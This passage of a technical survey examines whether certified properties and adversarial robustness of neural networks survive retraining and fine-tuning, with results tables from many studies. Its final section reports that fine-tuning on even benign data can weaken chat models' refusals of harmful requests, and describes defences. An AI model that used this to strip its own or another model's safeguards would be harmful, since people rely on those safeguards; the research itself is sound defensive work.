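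The full method preserved every property and added less than 10% to the training time. Using the synthesized data alone preserved all but one property. Only one ACAS Xu network needed its biases changed, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. The robustness regions were small, with each pixel varying by 0.01 for digits and 0.001 for CIFAR-10, so ten samples probably represented them well. Larger regions might need the repair step more often.

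The loss in accuracy is clearest on CIFAR-10. Retraining with 20% of the old data and no certificates gave 46.8% accuracy but kept only four of the 25 properties. Adding the full method kept all 25 but reduced accuracy to 39.8%.

### Penalties without a final check

Other methods use a penalty but don't check the result, so their guarantees are conditional. In *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) train a second network that generates the classifier's weights for each task, and penalise changes to the weights it generates for old tasks. Under their theorem, a robustness certificate survives if no class score shifts by more than half the certified margin.

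This is the margin argument from differential verification, applied to scores that can move in opposite directions, but the theorem measures the shift only at the original sample. An update can change the output elsewhere in the region without changing it at that sample, so a valid proof would have to bound the shift at every input in the region. Even then, the penalty would encourage small shifts without enforcing them. *HINT* (2024), which generates weight intervals in a similar way, has the same weakness because its guarantee against forgetting holds only while the penalty remains effective.

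A penalty is more useful when a proof follows it. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) describes a routine that combines the two for networks that control physical systems. The developer trains the controller, then tries to certify that it will keep the system stable. If certification fails, the developer returns to training with a penalty on the violated condition. The penalty is a heuristic, but any controller that passes certification will keep the system stable, regardless of how it was trained.

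### Guarantees that hold for any weights

A designer can avoid both boxes and repairs by choosing an architecture that can't violate the property. Several kinds of property allow this.

Output projection constrains the network's output by moving any unsafe output to the nearest safe one, as in the earlier example that replaced y by the larger of y and 0.5. The rule can also depend on the input. The ACAS Xu property in Pham and Sun's test forbids one of five actions in a certain region of inputs. A final step could check whether the input is in that region and, if so, remove the forbidden action. In reinforcement learning, this approach is called shielding. *SafeAdapt* notes that a shield has to keep running after deployment and can hide that the agent has forgotten how to behave safely.

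**Monotonicity.** A network is monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. This holds for every input if all the connection weights are non-negative and the activation functions never decrease, as with ReLU. If each weight is stored as eᵛ and training adjusts v, the weights always stay positive, so retraining can't break monotonicity. The monotone layer described earlier, from *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, relies on a similar constraint.

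The fairness properties in Pham and Sun's census test, which require that the output not depend on a person's gender, would hold for any weights if the network never received gender as an input. The network could still infer gender from other inputs, but the verified properties didn't rule that out either.

**Limited sensitivity.** If the software divides every weight matrix by its norm whenever the norm exceeds 1, a ReLU network is 1-Lipschitz, so moving the input by a distance ε changes the lead of one class over another by at most √2·ε. The lead itself depends on the weights, so a particular image can still change class after retraining. To prove robustness again for that image, the developer only has to run the network on it once and check that the correct class leads every rival by more than √2·ε. For ε = 0.5, a lead of 0.71 is enough.

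A designer can write down all of these properties without knowing what the network will learn, which isn't true of local robustness around a particular image. The restrictions can also rule out functions that the task might require. For example, a monotone network can't learn that both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous.

A developer can also freeze the old network and add new neurons for each task. The old part still computes the same function, so all its proofs remain valid. Wołczyk and colleagues object that such systems require a label for the task each input belongs to, which is often unavailable in deployment. If the network chooses between old and new classes for the same input, the developer also has to verify that no new class can score higher than the correct old one.

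A system that keeps the old network can limit how far new predictions depart from the old ones. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) does this for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Its system adjusts the old network's internal values and returns the new prediction only if every class keeps at least e⁻ʰ times its old probability, where h is a limit set in advance. Otherwise, it returns the old prediction.

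With h = 0.1, each class keeps at least 90% of its old probability. If an earlier proof showed that the correct class has a probability of at least 0.6 throughout a region, its new probability is at least 0.54, which is more than half, so the predicted class can't change. In the main test, on a network of research papers, the improvement was small, equivalent to raising the probability of the right answer by about 0.65% of its previous value. A prediction took 1.42 times as long as with the old neural network alone.

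### Repeated updates

The weights have less room to change after each task, because they must stay inside all the earlier boxes as well as the new one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' procedure stops training if the intersection of the boxes becomes empty. Wołczyk and colleagues found that InterContiNet could still learn after 20 tasks on CIFAR-100, but they warn that very long series of tasks or very deep networks could leave no room.

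Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, tested such a constraint on language models that store each weight as one of 16 values. Training could move a weight only within the interval that rounds to the same stored value, so rounding always recovers the original model. Each update used up a roughly constant share of the remaining room for weights to move. For a small model, they estimated that an unbroken series of updates could absorb in total only 2.3 to 3.4 times as much as the first task did.

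Rounding the updated weights to new stored values can restore the room, but this amounts to releasing a new model. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on six tasks in sequence, with this rounding after every second task and continued retraining on samples of the old material. The model retained at least 94% of what it had first learned on each earlier task, but the share of new facts it could recall just after learning them fell from 76% to 38%.

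The method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can also give the weights room to change again if the developer has kept some old examples. It uses them to compute a new box around the latest weights, instead of keeping the weights inside the original box.

All 25 of Pham and Sun's certified properties survived four rounds of retraining on both image classifiers, with each round adding two classes. However, accuracy across the ten digits ended at 34%. The final network correctly classified 64% of zeros and 78% of ones, because its certificates concerned those digits, and 95% of eights and 97% of nines, because it had just learned them. Its accuracy was zero on the digits from two to seven, which had no certificates and were no longer in the training data. When retraining included 20% of the old data, overall accuracy was 89.5%.

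### The largest networks tested

Confining weights to a box is easy even at a very large scale. Liu and colleagues confined 24 billion weights of one language model and checked every one. But their box guarantees only that the original file is recoverable, not that the updated model behaves well. In one case, they clipped the result of a failed training run back into the box. Every weight was inside its interval, yet the model's predictions were useless. Proving something about every network in a box is much harder:

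| Method | Largest network tested | Weights that could change | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wołczyk and colleagues | AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | All layers | Accuracy on the training examples |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | ResNet18 and several language-model embeddings | Only the classifier on top | Average accuracy on earlier tasks |
| *SafeAdapt* | Two hidden layers of 256 neurons | All layers | Every dangerous state in a small game |
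| Pham and Sun | 1,500 hidden neurons | All layers | Every input in small regions |

Certified boxes allow so little change to the early layers of a deep network that they may in practice permit only last-layer fine-tuning. Of the four methods, only Pham and Sun's was tested on specifications that cover a continuous region of inputs. The box methods could cover such regions by using intervals for the inputs too, but the boxes would then be smaller.

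## Does the robustness of a pretrained model survive fine-tuning?

For a new task, developers usually take a large model pretrained on general data and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset of their own. If the pretrained model was robust, they would like the fine-tuned model to be robust too. But the new task usually has different classes, so the old specifications can't be reused as they are. For example, a proof that the network keeps classifying a photo as "tabby cat" is of no use once the network sorts images into types of aircraft.

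Of the several measures of robustness that researchers use, only certified accuracy is a formal guarantee. It is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a proof of robustness. For large pretrained models, the proof usually comes from randomized smoothing, whose guarantees have a small chance of being wrong.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the model's loss, while keeping the total change within a limit. A stronger attack might succeed where PGD failed, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the strongest attack within that limit. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier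 with five hidden layers on the features of an ordinary image model. Its accuracy under PGD was 6.61%, compared with 0% for a single new layer, but an attack with a different loss function reduced the deeper classifier's accuracy to 0%. They suspected that the extra layers had made PGD's gradients vanish without making the model more robust.

For language models, researchers mostly measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. This is learned behaviour, tested on a fixed list of prompts.

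### Certified accuracy after fine-tuning

Few experiments have measured how fine-tuning affects certified accuracy. One example is Pham and Sun's counts of surviving properties in small networks. For larger networks, the most direct evidence comes from Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*. They pretrained image classifiers on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and certified the results with randomized smoothing. Some of the training added Gaussian noise to the images, which teaches a network to give consistent answers on the noisy copies that smoothing uses. Each table cell gives the accuracy on unaltered images, then the certified accuracy for perturbations of length up to 0.25.

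| Pretraining images | Fine-tuning images | All layers fine-tuned | Only the last layer fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 97.8%, 10.1% | 94.3%, 10.1% |
| Noisy | Clean | 94.4%, 21.6% | 84.8%, 65.9% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 83.1%, 72.6% | 77.9%, 72.6% |
| Clean and noisy | Clean | 98.0%, 71.4% | 96.0%, 67.3% |

A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10% on ten equally common classes, so a certified accuracy of 10.1% is barely better. The second row shows the loss from full fine-tuning most clearly. The network had a certified accuracy of 65.9% when its earlier layers were frozen, but 21.6% when every layer was fine-tuned on clean images. Strictly, this compares two fine-tuned networks rather than one network before and after fine-tuning, because the pretrained network had no CIFAR-10 classes and so no certified accuracy on them.

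The last row shows that full fine-tuning doesn't have to destroy certified robustness. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the network has to change. A network pretrained only on noisy images must adapt to clean images as well as new classes, and it loses its robustness in the process. A network pretrained on both noisy and clean images needs smaller adjustments. They also found that batch normalization harms the transfer, because its averages over many images shift when the noisy ones are removed, so they replaced it with a method that normalizes each image separately.

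In a comparison with 11 earlier methods, mixed pretraining had the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 (80.1%, compared with 74.9% for the next best). At a radius of 1, its certified accuracy was 31.6%, lower than the best earlier method's 39.8%.

Robustness can also pass to a network that starts from new random weights. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) trains such a network to match the outputs of a certifiably robust teacher on noisy images. As with fine-tuning, the old network helps only with training, and the developer still has to certify the new one from the beginning.

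### Why freezing the features helps

A classifier can be divided into a feature extractor g, which is every layer except the last, and a last layer that turns the features into class scores. Training only a new last layer is called linear probing. The score of class j is wⱼ·g(x) + bⱼ, where wⱼ is that class's row of weights, so the lead of the chosen class c over a rival j is

mⱼ(x) = (w_c − wⱼ)·g(x) + b_c − bⱼ.

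If a perturbation δ changes the input, the biases cancel and the lead changes by (w_c − wⱼ)·(g(x + δ) − g(x)). A product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Suppose D is a proved limit on how far any permitted perturbation can move the features. The class then can't change as long as, for every rival j,

‖w_c − wⱼ‖·D < mⱼ(x).

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove essentially this condition. D depends on the extractor, the image and the permitted perturbations, but not on the labels, so a developer who has proved it once can check each new last layer with a single run of the network. Full fine-tuning changes g, so the old D no longer applies, and an ordinary loss on clean images has no term that keeps the new D small.

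The hidden layer of the small network can serve as a feature extractor for a new task. A perturbation of length ε moves its features (h1, h2) by at most √2·ε. If the new task has two classes, training might produce a last layer in which one class leads the other by 2·h1 − h2 − 1. At the input (0.6, 0.2), h1 is 0.8 and h2 is 0.4, so the lead is 0.2. The weight vector (2, −1) has length √5, so the predicted class cannot change for ε below 0.2/(√5·√2), or 0.063. If a second training run gives a lead of 3·h1 − 2·h2 − 1.4, the lead at this input is again 0.2 and the bound on the features still holds, but the weight vector is longer, so the guarantee shrinks to ε below 0.039.

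For a deep network, D is the hard part. Multiplying the layers' norms gives a valid limit, but usually a very loose one, unless the designer has built the extractor to have limited sensitivity. Nern and colleagues instead estimated the feature change by attacking the extractor. An attack may miss the worst perturbation, so their experiment tests the condition without proving anything about the networks. They used extractors that others had trained for robustness on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet and trained new last layers for three tasks:

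| Pretraining and new task | Correct under attack | Meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image (scenes) | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, but so did many images that did not meet it. The condition allows for a perturbation that moves the features straight towards the rival class, which real perturbations rarely do.

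Smoothing can supply a limit on feature change for a much larger extractor. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average an encoder's features over many noisy copies of an image. Their guarantee concerns cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Let s be the average similarity between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean image, and let S = (1 + s)/2. For any perturbation of length up to ε, the similarity between the smoothed features of the perturbed image and the original features of the clean one is at least

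2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. With S = 0.95 and a perturbation half as long as σ, the bound is 0.75.

This works with classifiers that compare an image's features with a reference vector for each class and choose the most similar class. If two vectors of length 1 have a similarity of 0.75, the distance D between them is 0.71. The chosen class is safe from a rival if its lead in similarity over that rival exceeds 0.71 times the distance between their reference vectors. A developer can therefore change the list of classes without repeating the noisy runs for images already certified.

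The similarity is often low for an encoder that never saw noise in training. Xia and colleagues keep the encoder's weights unchanged and add two small trained modules, one that removes noise from the input and one that corrects the features. They apply the method to several large vision encoders, including CLIP, which is trained to match images with text.

### What has to be certified again

Freezing the extractor avoids having to prove D again for images that already have a bound, but new images need new bounds. Even a robust extractor's features may change much more on these images. Nern and colleagues measured an average feature change of 1.27 on ImageNet, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, which matches the poor results in the table. Their measure needs no labels, so a developer can use it as an early warning before training a last layer.

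The new last layer has new weights and produces new margins, so the developer has to check the condition for every image and every rival class. Running the network takes little compute, but someone also has to decide the correct label for each image. The method for reusing random samples after compression doesn't help when the classes change, because it relies on the old and new networks usually giving the same answer.

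Resizing images can also change what a certificate covers. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and many ImageNet models take 224-pixel inputs. If each pixel is copied into a 7-by-7 block, a perturbation of Euclidean length ε in the small image has length 7ε in the large one. A certificate with radius 0.7 for the large image therefore covers only perturbations up to length 0.1 in the original. A limit on the change to each pixel would stay the same.

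After full fine-tuning, the developer has to certify everything again. How long this takes depends on the method. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses a local limit on an encoder's sensitivity and reports certifying images 9 to 12 times as fast as methods that first remove noise with a diffusion model. One of those methods took over 25 minutes per image.

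### Early experiments on robust transfer

Most of the evidence on pretrained image models comes from attacks. Shafahi and colleagues started with networks that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on images altered by an attack. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 45.8% compared with ordinary training, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.0% to 87.3%.

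In one experiment, researchers divided a robust network into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained those on clean images from the same dataset. Robust accuracy didn't fall when they retrained only the final blocks, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more of the network. They concluded that the robustness came mainly from the features.

Robust networks kept some robustness on new tasks when only the last layer was retrained on clean images. A robust network moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 this way was 72.1% accurate on clean images and 17.7% accurate under attack, compared with 83.1% and 0% for an ordinary source network. Robustness transferred better between similar tasks. When the source network had learned half the CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy under attack was 25.2% on the same half and 15.9% on the other.

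Shafahi and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by training every layer with a penalty on the distance between the new features and the old ones. The table shows the effect of the penalty's strength on transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10.

| Penalty strength | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
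| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Features frozen | 72.1% | 17.7% |

When the penalty was very weak, fine-tuning removed nearly all the robustness. At a penalty strength of 0.005, the network was as robust as with frozen features and 7 points more accurate. The penalty compares features only on clean training images, so it can't establish a bound D for perturbed images.

*CARTL* (2021) found that retraining only the last layer often gave poor accuracy on the new task, and that retraining the last few layers could raise both accuracy and robustness. The best number of layers to freeze therefore depends on how well the pretrained features suit the new task.

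### When full fine-tuning keeps more robustness

Nern and colleagues compared linear probing, full fine-tuning, and linear probing followed by full fine-tuning on clean images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Pretraining and new task | Last layer only | All layers | Last layer, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 70.9%, 42.2% | 94.2%, 3.9% | 93.9%, 1.4% |
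| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 84.0%, 56.2% | 95.1%, 40.0% | 95.0%, 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 78.5%, 56.8% | 90.1%, 7.5% | 89.2%, 27.1% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 92.4%, 15.8% | 98.6%, 38.4% | 98.5%, 44.5% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 87.2%, 0% | 95.7%, 63.5% | 95.6%, 73.9% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 91.2%, 85.3% | 93.9%, 85.8% | 93.9%, 85.9% |

Freezing did better in every comparison with the CIFAR-100 extractor, while full fine-tuning did at least as well as freezing with the ImageNet one. The feature measurements explain much of this difference. In the first row, full fine-tuning raised the average feature change from 0.98 to 8.93. In the fourth, the frozen features were already very sensitive to CIFAR-10 images, and fine-tuning lowered the average change from 15.7 to 12.6. Freezing preserves robustness only if the extractor was already robust on the new images.

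Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) found the same dependence on the task in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned robust vision transformers on clean images with six methods, including low-rank adapters. On Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects, linear probing kept at least 20 points more robust accuracy than any other method, at similar clean accuracy, but it had no clear advantage on CIFAR-10. Low-rank adapters also change the features, so they don't preserve D either.

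*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked robustness throughout fine-tuning. The study used seven methods to fine-tune 231 models, all starting from an ordinary vision transformer with no adversarial training. On Caltech256, with each pixel varying by at most 1/255, robust accuracy rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy rose to about 90%. Li and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in robustness to the network first adapting its general features to the task, then gaining its last few points of accuracy from fine details that an attack can easily alter.

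Li and colleagues scored each method on how well it balanced the two kinds of accuracy. Low-rank adapters scored higher than full fine-tuning on four of five datasets. Linear probing scored lowest on three, which is consistent with the earlier results because these models had little robustness to preserve. Stopping fine-tuning early may preserve more robustness than the choice of method does, but it would reduce accuracy somewhat.

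### Robust fine-tuning and its cost

A developer can also use adversarial training during fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues measured how much of a model's final robustness comes from this training and how much is inherited from the pretrained model. On Caltech256, adversarial training accounted for 99% of the final robustness when a robust model was fully fine-tuned, but only 13% with linear probing.

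The combined method first trains the last layer adversarially with the features frozen, then trains all the layers. The table gives averages over five datasets. AutoAttack is a stronger test that combines four attacks.

| Adversarial fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 79.0% | 44.9% |
| Low-rank adapters | 77.7% | 50.6% |
| All layers | 76.3% | 48.3% |
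| Last layer, then low-rank adapters | 81.4% | 53.7% |
| Last layer, then all layers | 84.0% | 57.0% |

The second stage seems to have added nothing on a dataset of dog breeds, where the last row's network had the same clean accuracy and AutoAttack score as linear probing alone. Inherited robustness also has a limited range. The source model had trained against changes of 4/255 per pixel. On the dog breeds, linear probing beat low-rank adapters by 73.5% to 63.3% at that size, but at 8/255 it fell just behind, with 30.9% to 32.4%.

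Hua and colleagues conclude that a robust pretrained model is necessary, because robust accuracy stayed below 5% with linear probing from an ordinary one, even with adversarial training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) qualifies this conclusion with tests of 1,440 combinations of pretrained model, loss, fine-tuning method and dataset, measuring accuracy on clean images, under three types of attack, and with everyday faults such as blur. Robust pretrained models took the top three places for linear probing and for short runs of full fine-tuning. After 50 passes through the data, a model with ordinary pretraining ranked first overall, and the best robust one ranked ninth.

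The best long run averaged 66% accuracy across all the tests, compared with about 43% for the best linear probe and 41% for the best short run. These attacks were smaller than most of the attacks Hua and colleagues used, and the score includes clean accuracy, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. A robust starting point appears to matter most when the developer can't train for long.

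Adversarial fine-tuning takes a lot of computation because every training image has to be attacked. The *Guide* puts the computation at about ten times that of ordinary fine-tuning when each attack has ten steps. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with single-step attacks came within 0.08 to 1.22 percentage points of the robustness achieved with multi-step attacks, which took 4.2 times as long. Starting from an ordinary pretrained model can also make the model learn the new task more slowly. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reduces this problem by varying the strength of the attacks on a schedule.

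Low-rank adapters take less compute to train but lose some protection. For vision transformers, *Elytra* (2025) found that adapters trained against attacks improved accuracy on both altered and clean images. In conventional adversarial training, networks with fewer frozen layers resisted attacks better. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) trains adapters on CLIP while perturbing both the inputs and the weights, so that the resulting model tolerates small changes to both. Adapters can also make a model certifiable when the original was not. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) uses them to make an ordinary vision transformer accurate on noisy images so that randomized smoothing can certify it, and *Certifying Adapters* (2024) takes a similar approach.

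Accuracy remains low when one model has to serve many tasks. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP on images and captions from the web, then tested it on 14 classification datasets without further training. Training the model to match altered images to their captions gave an average robust accuracy of 35.6% for changes of 1/255 per pixel. Adding penalties to keep the features and scores of altered images stable raised this to 38.4%, with 55.8% accuracy on clean images.

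Theory from simplified settings suggests that robustness from pretraining can carry over to new tasks, but sometimes with lower accuracy on clean inputs. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves for a small network that adversarial pretraining can produce features that stay robust when a new last layer is trained on clean data, while ordinary pretraining can produce features that don't. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies models that learn a new task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. With enough data, one adversarially pretrained model can be as robust as possible on every task in the family studied, but it can still lose accuracy on clean inputs.

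### Refusals in fine-tuned language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and others then fine-tune those models for specific tasks. To measure the effect on refusals, researchers send the model a standard list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and a second language model judges whether each reply is safe. The attack success rate is the share of replies judged unsafe. Before fine-tuning, this rate is close to zero for a well-trained chat model.

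Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even if the new training data is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which about 100 benign examples were enough to weaken safety severely. Filters for toxic text don't help because the examples contain none. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, on school maths problems using ordinary low-rank adapters. Both became substantially less safe, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful material.

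This resembles catastrophic forgetting, since the maths problems contain no harmful requests for the model to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that benign fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that directs the model towards a refusal. If so, the model can lose the behaviour quickly but also recover it.

However, a model can learn the task without losing as much safety. *RefusalGuard* describes a method that restricts fine-tuning so that it disturbs the internal features involved in refusal as little as possible. After training on the maths problems, models fine-tuned this way stayed much safer than those with ordinary adapters and solved the problems about as well.

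None of these measurements is a certificate, because a model that refuses every request on the list may comply with a reworded one, and the judge can make mistakes. A proof would need precise definitions of the requests to cover and of an unsafe reply, and a verifier that can handle the whole model. For now, a developer who fine-tunes a chat model has to repeat the safety tests on the new version, even if the training data looks harmless.
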